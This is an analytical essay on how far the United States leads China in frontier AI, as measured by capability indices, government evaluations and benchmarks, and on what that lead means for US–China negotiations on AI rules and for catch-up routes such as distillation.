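# How long the American lead in frontier AI lasts, and what it means for negotiating international AI rules

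## The claim that the United States is two years ahead

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and the American companies are ahead. The size of their lead became a diplomatic matter in 2026, when the two governments began to discuss common arrangements for the technology. On 26 September, the day Xi Jinping returned to Beijing from a three-day summit in Washington (covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), President Donald Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He added that some people say two years, and that he was "not looking to open it up". Three days later, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt US companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

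Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lead. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the United States could hold "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted that the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026).

Bessent was describing a protocol on best practices, meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while Trump was refusing to govern the technology jointly. Their positions are still in tension, because a country that is ahead can ask for more in a negotiation but has less need to negotiate.

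Trump's estimate of the American lead has varied. On 11 September he said "I would say a year", according to ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’*. On 28 September he put it at a year to a year and a half, with "no one in third place", according to Fakti.bg's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle*. Two months later he said the United States was "10 years ahead of anybody because of that chip", according to Anews' *Trump says Nvidias new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete* (2026).

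Trump did not say who believes the United States is two years ahead. The figure may come from an estimate by American officials of "up to two years", reported in August 2025 in the Bloomberg column *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*. The estimate directly follows a sentence about semiconductors, so it may not refer to AI models. By most measurements, the lead in models is closer to seven months.

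### The companies, and what "rules" could mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The most relevant American companies here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. The best-known Chinese companies are DeepSeek, a start-up whose models drew worldwide attention in 2025, and Alibaba, an internet company. Nvidia, in California, designs the specialised chips used for most of this work, and the US government restricts which of them it may sell to China.

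Most American frontier models are closed, meaning customers send requests to the company's computers without getting a copy of the model. Chinese companies more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), private money and a race for the best model and the most computing power have driven the American industry, while China has focused more on open models and industrial use, with heavy state subsidies. American firms have also adopted the cheap Chinese models, and Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own to compete.

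"International AI rules" can mean very different arrangements. The weakest only set up communication between governments. The September summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but neither obliges anyone to build anything differently. Bessent's protocol would go a little further by requiring companies to guard their models in some agreed way. Common safety tests, or a duty to tell the other government about dangerous results, would be stronger still. The strongest rules would limit development itself and give each side some means of checking that the other complies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a long-term aim of this kind, a "speed limit on the rate of AI progress" that the two countries would keep together, though he thinks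 it would be very difficult. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports his remark and the objections to it.

Rules can also come from groups that include China or the United States but not both. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, through which it works with Japan, Britain, Australia and others on AI supply chains.

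How much a rule disadvantages the leader depends on where it falls in this range. An incident line doesn't reduce a lead, while a speed limit restrains the fast development that produced it. People who favour talks "because we are ahead" and people who oppose them for the same reason may be picturing different rules.

### Four meanings of being ahead

"Two years ahead" sounds like a single quantity, but people use the phrase for at least four.

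The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. For example, The Washington Post reported in July 2026 that British government security researchers had found a Chinese model released in June to be about as good at computer hacking as American models from four to seven months earlier. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the two at one moment, on some scale. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. The *duration of the lead* is how long the leader will stay in front.

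Suppose AI ability could be measured in points, and the leader has 100 points and gains one a month. A follower with 93 points is seven months behind. If it also gains one point a month, the scores will be 112 and 105 after a year, and the follower will still be seven months behind after ten years. A short lag can therefore last indefinitely if both sides improve at the same rate.

Suppose the leader's progress then triples to three points a month. Seven months later, the leader is at 121 and the follower, still seven months behind, has just reached 100. The lag is the same, but the gap in capability has tripled from 7 points to 21, a change that measuring the lead only in months would miss.

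A leader can also be two years ahead and lose its lead after one year. If the leader scores 100 and steadily gains one point a month, a follower two years behind scores 76. If the follower then gains three points a month, it closes the gap by two points a month and catches up after twelve months, when both score 112.

| Case | Calendar lag | Capability gap | Catch-up time | Duration of the lead |
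|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 1 point a month | 7 months | 7 points | 7 months | No end |
| Both gain 3 points a month | 7 months | 21 points | 7 months | No end |
| Leader gains 1, follower gains 3 | 24 months | 24 points | 8 months | 12 months |

The time a follower needs to catch up equals its calendar lag only if it closes the gap as fast as the leader originally advanced. In the second case, a follower that slowed to one point a month would need 21 months to reach a leader that had stopped. Part of a follower's speed may also come from the leader. The US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. To the extent that Chinese companies keep up this way, they would have nothing new to extract once the leader stopped, and could close the rest of the gap more slowly.

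Published estimates mix these quantities. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* includes an estimate by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that a Chinese company matches the best new American model roughly six to 18 months after its release. That is a forecast about today's best model, so it is closer to a catch-up time, although the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. The British finding describes the past, so the two could differ by months and both be correct.

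Calendar lag is the most popular of the four because it does not require a scale of AI ability. A tester only needs to find the date when the leader's models were about as good as the ones being tested. Nobody has a scale on which a point means the same thing at every level, so any statement about the capability gap is less reliable than it looks. Yet the capability gap is what would matter in a confrontation, and a government deciding whether to negotiate this year or later needs to know how long the lead will last.

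### Ahead in what?

Each of those quantities also depends on what is being compared. Released models are the easiest to compare because outsiders can test them, but even then the result varies with the method. Stanford University's annual AI Index, which Fortune (2026) summarised in April, counted 50 top models from the United States and 30 from China, and concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". A count of top models does not show which country has the best one or how much better it is. The index also put China ahead in share of research citations, at 20.6 per cent to 12.6 per cent.

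The lead in unreleased models is harder to measure. A company has a new model for some time before selling it, and may first test it or use it for its own research. The true lead is larger than public tests show if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if the reverse is true. This lead is also the hardest for a negotiator to demonstrate to the other side, since proving it would mean revealing what the company had chosen to keep private.

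The American advantage looks widest in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and Trump was referring to compute when he said ten years. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact there was a "really big difference" in both the quality and the quantity of chips the two countries can make. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan compared companies' AI spending. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

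Dollars are a rough measure of computing power, since they also pay for land, buildings and electricity, but those costs are unlikely to explain a difference this large. The American lead in the models themselves is much smaller; Chan put it at "several months or more". A lead in compute need not produce an equal lead in models, because a country can also use compute to serve more customers or run more experiments, and its rival may make up part of the difference with other inputs. Experts told PolitiFact that China has the advantage in talent and electricity generation.

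China may even be ahead in practical use. Chinese factories installed more than 295,000 industrial robots in the year that the Stanford index covers, against 34,200 in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate by China's industry ministry that over 60 per cent of large Chinese manufacturers would have adopted "some form" of AI in production by the end of 2025. That is a government's figure for its own programme, and it uses a broad definition of adoption. Factory robots also need not contain anything resembling a frontier model. Still, the small, cheap AI applications that factories use do not require the best chips, so American chip restrictions do little to hold them back.

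A June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, called a model lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to absorb AI technology. If that is right, the side with a slightly older model but faster procurement could be the stronger one. The argument is most convincing for equipment that soldiers must train with and maintain, and weaker for hacking, where a small team can use a new model soon after getting access to it.

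### The case for negotiating early and the case for staying closed

Bessent's remark contains half of an argument. Written out in full, the case for negotiating while ahead has four premises:

1. The United States leads.
2. Its lead will shrink.
3. A country that leads gets better terms than it would get as an equal.
4. Terms that the two sides agree now will still hold once the lead has gone.

If all four are true, every month of delay weakens the American bargaining position, and an agreement reached today would preserve some of the advantage after the technology had stopped providing it. Bessent asserted the first and third, which support the view that the United States can negotiate. The conclusion that it should settle soon also depends on the second and fourth, and a person can accept his statement without believing either.

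The lead in the first premise has to be one that the other side cares about. Chinese officials who think wide adoption matters more than having the best model may not feel very far behind.

Whether the gap is shrinking depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. If a follower stays seven months behind while progress slows for everyone, the time lag is constant but the capability gap narrows. The British researchers found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but they measured only one skill, so their result is only weak evidence about general ability.

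The better terms in the third premise might mean that China accepts inspections it would otherwise refuse, or that the rules count and limit things in ways that suit American companies. China has to agree to them, and it may prefer to wait. When Amodei published an essay in September that called for slowing AI development, keeping the restrictions on chip sales and cooperating with China, the state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Before the September summit, a social media account with links to Chinese state media said substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for American companies. Others in China were warmer, including Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, who told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

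The fourth premise is the most demanding. It requires China, after catching up, to keep promises it made when it was weaker, even though it would then have both the means and a motive to break them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break it.

In arguing for staying closed, Trump accepts the first premise but disputes most of the rest. His central belief is that the race has a winner. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins AI" wins, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. On this view, rules mainly slow down the leading country. He also does not accept that refusing rules means neglecting safety, since winning would itself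 help to deal with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

In November he softened his position a little. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* he did not "mind guardrails" but opposed any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position". He added that China has no guardrails, which is false as stated, because China requires companies to label AI-generated content and to register their models with the authorities. Those are domestic rules, though, and they do not limit how capable a Chinese model may become. An American negotiator would presumably want a guardrail that does.

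David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, objects to the fourth premise. He said on Fox News in September that China has "already rejected" slowing down, and that nobody could check whether it was honouring a commitment, whereas inspectors could check Soviet nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. His objection applies to limits on development, but it has little force against an incident line, because whether the line works is plain to see whenever there is an incident.

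Amodei takes a position between these two. He wants both to hold China back with chip restrictions and to negotiate with it, which in effect works against the second premise while relying on the third. Beijing's reaction shows the problem with doing both, because the measures that protect the lead also make the invitation to negotiate look like containment.

Trump's case for staying closed also makes an unstated assumption about how long the lead will last. If the aim is to win, the race must end at some point, and the United States must still be ahead when it does. The year, year and a half or two years he cites in support is a calendar lag, which measures how far ahead the United States is now. Whatever the length of that lag, the lead could end next year or never.

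## How far behind Chinese models are

Almost every broad comparison of released models puts the United States ahead of China. Most estimates from 2026 put China four to ten months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests the estimates use and how they convert scores into time.

### From test scores to months

The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. It uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. A single benchmark is little use for tracking a lead over several years. Once both countries' models score near 100 per cent, it can't show which are better, and models from 2023 would have scored close to zero on a benchmark hard enough for today's. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging all models by one fixed set.

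Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each AI model has a single underlying ability, θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

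A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises with ability. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models with abilities of 130, 140 and 150 would score about 27, 50 and 73 per cent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because enough models share benchmarks to place them all on one scale. On Epoch's scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

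Epoch converts the gap in points into a lag in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between that date and the day in question.

In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model in the index was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. It had passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.0 and held the American record until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. No Chinese model had matched o3's score of 146.8, so the lag was eight months.

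Chinese models have lagged the best American models by an average of seven months, counting every day since 2023. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that set an overall record in that time was American. The longest lag ran from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

Between Chinese releases, the lag grows by a day every day because the best Chinese model stays the same. It drops suddenly when a better one appears. A comparison made in the week of a big Chinese release therefore measures the lag near its lowest, whereas Epoch's average includes the months between releases.

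The lag on any one day is also less certain than it looks. The American record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point error changes the estimated lag by nearly four weeks. Epoch's error range for Qwen3-Max's score was 139.8 to 153.2. When Epoch refitted the index with more data in 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost two points, enough to count as tied with o3. That revision alone would shorten the December 2025 lag by weeks or months. The long-run average is more reliable because many such errors cancel out.

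Epoch AI's US–China series stops in December 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch compared the best open-weight models, led by Chinese ones such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with the best closed models. The scores can fairly be read as showing a lag of four, six or about seven months, depending on the method. Epoch found an average lag of four months under a lenient rule, which counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of repeated fits on resampled data. The lag rose to six months when the open model's central estimate had to be higher. The average gap in ability was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

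A later Epoch comparison covers only hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a simpler version of Epoch's method, in which tasks differ in difficulty but all have the same slope, and gave equal weight to software engineering, hacking, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

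The gap varied widely between those subjects. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44 per cent against 78 on PortBench, a set of unpublished tasks in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and 32 per cent against 71 on a set of hard hacking challenges. Over the whole suite, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

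DeepSeek had published results that implied a lag of only about two months. On the benchmarks the company chose, V4 was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The two estimates differ by six months almost entirely because each side used different tests. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included tasks that DeepSeek could not have trained on. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

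CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre "likely has its own political agenda", and objected that CAISI's chart shows China losing ground while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap. This is a reasonable ground for doubting the trend, but less so for doubting the eight-month figure, which is close to Epoch's average.

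CAISI's next result was also better for China. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the Chinese model, released on 16 June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of only four months. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2's coding between two versions of Opus newer than 4.6, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. No newer official evaluation covers a Chinese model's overall ability.

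### Why private tests show a wider gap

DeepSeek's results fit a wider pattern. *How far behind are open models?* (Tveit Ihle et al., 2026) uses scores from 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. For each benchmark, the paper sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model reached each threshold to when the first open-weight model did. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same ones 4.3 months later.

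Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. From July 2024 onwards, the results were similar for Chinese open models alone. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because developers of open models tune them to those tests or fail to remove the questions from their training data. This need not involve cheating, since a company that practises on the kinds of task in well-known tests will improve at those tasks more than at others.

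The private results are also flawed, and some of the flaws exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on third-party servers, where technical faults can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. The true lag for released models could well lie between the public and private results. Tveit Ihle and colleagues speculate that the gap in real work is larger still, because developers also train their models on the kinds of task found in private tests.

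### Votes and percentages

The gap looks smallest on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Stanford's AI Index reported the difference as 2.7 per cent. Its claim that China had nearly erased the American lead rests largely on this figure.

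The percentage means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any prediction about which model wins a vote. On the usual chess formula, a 39-point advantage means voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This preference is real but small, and it reflects the questions people happen to ask. Voters may like two models' emails equally even if only one of the models can break into a corporate network.

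Other percentages vary just as much. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, a record low. Seven weeks later the leading Chinese model's score on the Artificial Analysis index was 28 per cent below the leading American model's. To convert any of these figures into months, one would need to know how fast scores on that scale have been rising.

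### The argument over Kimi K3

The strongest claim that China had caught up came in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on the 16th, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Arena's test of building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI" and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

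The analyst scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's scale, where scaling01 estimated its score from the first available results. Agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps by itself, and short coding problems together make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

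Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks also favoured its model's strengths. Twenty-four tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. Even so, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

A week after the announcement, British and American government testers covered one of the missing subjects in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier.

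Fedasiuk had a point about everyday programming, where Kimi K3 was within weeks of the best American models. A customer choosing a coding assistant could reasonably have called that parity. Results on harder tasks matter more to a government concerned with cyberattacks or scientific research, and American models still led on those tasks.

The gap may have grown since. By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, so part of the difference from July may come from the new tests. The article also suggested that the lag could reach nine months. That forecast was based on tighter American controls and started from a September estimate by the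 software organisation Mozilla, which put the lag for open-weight models at three to six months. The article also presented Epoch's finding about hacking as a gap in general intelligence.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
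| Tveit Ihle and colleagues | Open and closed models, first half of 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, estimated Epoch score | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6–7 months |

### What the tests leave out

All of these estimates compare release dates, and American companies tend to wait longer before releasing a model. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. If an American company holds a model for three months and a Chinese company holds one for a week, a six-month lag between releases means a lag of nearly nine months between the dates the models were finished.

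Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives some idea of the delay between internal use and release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Fable 5, which has about the same estimated ability, went on general release in June, about three and a half months after staff got access to Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepted that one could argue for a lag of four to seven months, but only by counting from public release and ignoring models of the Mythos class.

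Treating "open-weight" and "Chinese" models as the same thing also distorts estimates of China's lag. The two groups overlap heavily today, but a study of open models can miss China's best, since Qwen3-Max, the Chinese leader at the end of 2025, was closed. The mismatch was larger in the past, when a study of open models could make China look closer to the frontier than it was, because the American company Meta made some of the strongest open models until 2024. Epoch found that open models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, less than half its figure for Chinese models over nearly the same period. Meta's models explain only part of the difference, because the two studies also used different rules for deciding when a model had caught up.

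Models can also reach similar test scores after being trained in different ways. Distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models, may raise a Chinese model's scores more than its ability on unfamiliar tasks.

### From years to months

Estimates of the American lead used to be much longer. Figures of two to four years were common between about 2022 and 2024, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as having once been "up to five years behind". Epoch's index begins in 2023, so it can't be used to test claims about earlier years. It does show that China matched GPT-4 14 months after its release in March 2023, ten months sooner than a two-year estimate would have predicted.

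The lag then shrank quickly. Tveit Ihle and colleagues found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Ten months later, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American ones. Early in 2026, Chinese developers were pessimistic about overtaking the United States before 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. By June, predictions had become more optimistic about China's progress. Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long".

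Researchers disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since R1. Tveit Ihle and colleagues found that it grew from early 2025 until the spring of 2026, while British government researchers found that it shrank in hacking. The safest reading is that the lag fell from years to months during 2024 and has moved up and down since.

### Could the lead be one to two years?

Released models suggest that China is less far behind than Trump says. If it had been two years behind in September 2026, its best model would have been about as good as o1-preview, released in September 2024, but DeepSeek had matched several of that model's scores by January 2025. An eighteen-month lag would put China level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, but Alibaba passed that model in July 2025. Even a one-year lag would mean that China had only just reached GPT-5, but Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above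 GPT-5 on Epoch's index in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 was as good as GPT-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

The case for a one-year lag is stronger if unreleased models count. Kimi K3's estimated score is close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February 2026, nearly eight months before Trump spoke. A one-year lag would mean that an American company had a model that good about four months before releasing it, which the history of Mythos Preview makes plausible. A two-year lag would require a delay of more than sixteen months, and no published evidence suggests one nearly that long.

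A supporter of the higher figures could instead mean the time China will take to match today's best American model. Extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 projected that China would reach Mythos Preview's estimated level in March 2027, 11 months after the model's announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai pointed to late December 2026, less than nine months after the announcement. These projections assume that recent rates of progress continue, and Mythos Preview's score is converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, but even the top of the range is below eighteen months.

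One year is therefore a defensible high estimate of the American lead, provided it includes unreleased models or refers to the time China will need to catch up. Eighteen months or more is longer than any lead measured here. For released models, six to eight months is the better estimate.

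## How a follower catches up

Chinese companies stay within six to eight months of the American frontier with a fraction of the computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Epoch considers compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, so one would expect a gap that large to leave the Chinese companies more than a few months behind.

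ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains the short lag with a comparison to cycling. A rider just behind another meets less wind and can hold the same speed with far less effort. Chinese AI companies "draft" behind American ones by learning from published work, buying training data once it gets cheap, copying the outputs of American models and perhaps stealing secrets, though they also invent things themselves.

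A channel for catching up shortens the lag only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI points out that if both sides adopt the same technique, a ten-fold gap in compute remains ten-fold.

### Ideas, data, people and theft

The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that something can be done. Epoch AI gives two examples. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several other companies had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. And a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on. Sometimes followers also copy the choice of what to work on. According to a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't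 launched ChatGPT in 2022.

Copying an idea still takes time. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to start a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. Working out which parts of the method matter takes longer. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so borrowed ideas haven't removed their need for research. American companies also read Chinese papers and study Chinese open models. Epoch therefore doubts that copied ideas make up for much of a ten-fold gap in compute.

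Open weights save a follower more work than a paper does, because the follower can start from a finished model. The best American models are closed, but Chinese companies can build on each other's open models. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter AI Proem, cites a person at a Chinese laboratory who said that Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 builds on DeepSeek V3, and Z.ai's GLM-5 on DeepSeek V3.2. The newsletter did not verify either claim. Another person described a belief inside the company that months of experiments could still turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. If this is common, one strong Chinese company can help several others advance, and American companies have no control over it.

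Training data gets cheaper with age. American companies pay high prices for the newest datasets and practice environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading of a model's attempts. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers at a much lower price a few months later. A company that waits can spend the savings on something else. This favours the follower, though ChinaTalk doesn't estimate how many months it takes off the lead.

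Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions between China and America. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay there, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. American companies still pay more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It guesses that pay partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. On balance, these moves may well have helped America more than China.

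Theft could shrink the American lead more than any other single event. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that well-resourced groups with state backing can already steal a model's weights, and that AI companies can't currently prevent it. A thief with the weights of the best American model would have no lag on the day of the theft, but it would still need chips to run the model and would not automatically know how to build the next one. Theft is more dangerous if the stolen model can do AI research, because the thief could then use it to train successors.

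### Distillation

Distillation is the method of catching up that American companies complain about most. A language model first learns by imitating enormous amounts of text. Its developer then improves it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This is expensive because most attempts may fail. American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

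A second company can avoid part of that cost. It asks the stronger model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. It pays for the successful answers but not for the failures that came before them. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, explains that the company can use the recorded answers in several stages of training.

DeepSeek has shown how well copying a model can work, using its own models. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

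However, small models can learn only so much from distillation. Epoch AI compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. R1 itself scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. A company short of chips has trouble training and running a large model, so it gains less from distillation. Distilling on a large scale also takes substantial compute, according to an Anthropic report cited in IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Estimates of distillation's value therefore depend on how many chips the follower has.

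Much Chinese distillation is used to build smaller, cheaper models rather than frontier ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and The Straits Times published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters found that researchers and companies were using American models to prepare training material for such models, and that Beijing was encouraging distillation so that manufacturers could adopt AI more easily. This could extend China's lead in practical use without improving its best model.

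### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting training data from Claude. It counted about 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them, mostly on programming tasks that a model carries out by itself. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI reported Chinese groups had targeted its models too.

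According to Anthropic's September report, five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, more than ten times February's total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Alibaba alone had exchanged over 151 million messages in three months, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

The US government took up the complaint in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against companies that extract capabilities from American models. The White House issued a memo on the practice the next day, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts. In July Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, and Bessent threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale distillation. The release of Kimi K3 that month brought further accusations that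 Moonshot had distilled American models and trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries. In September Washington publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

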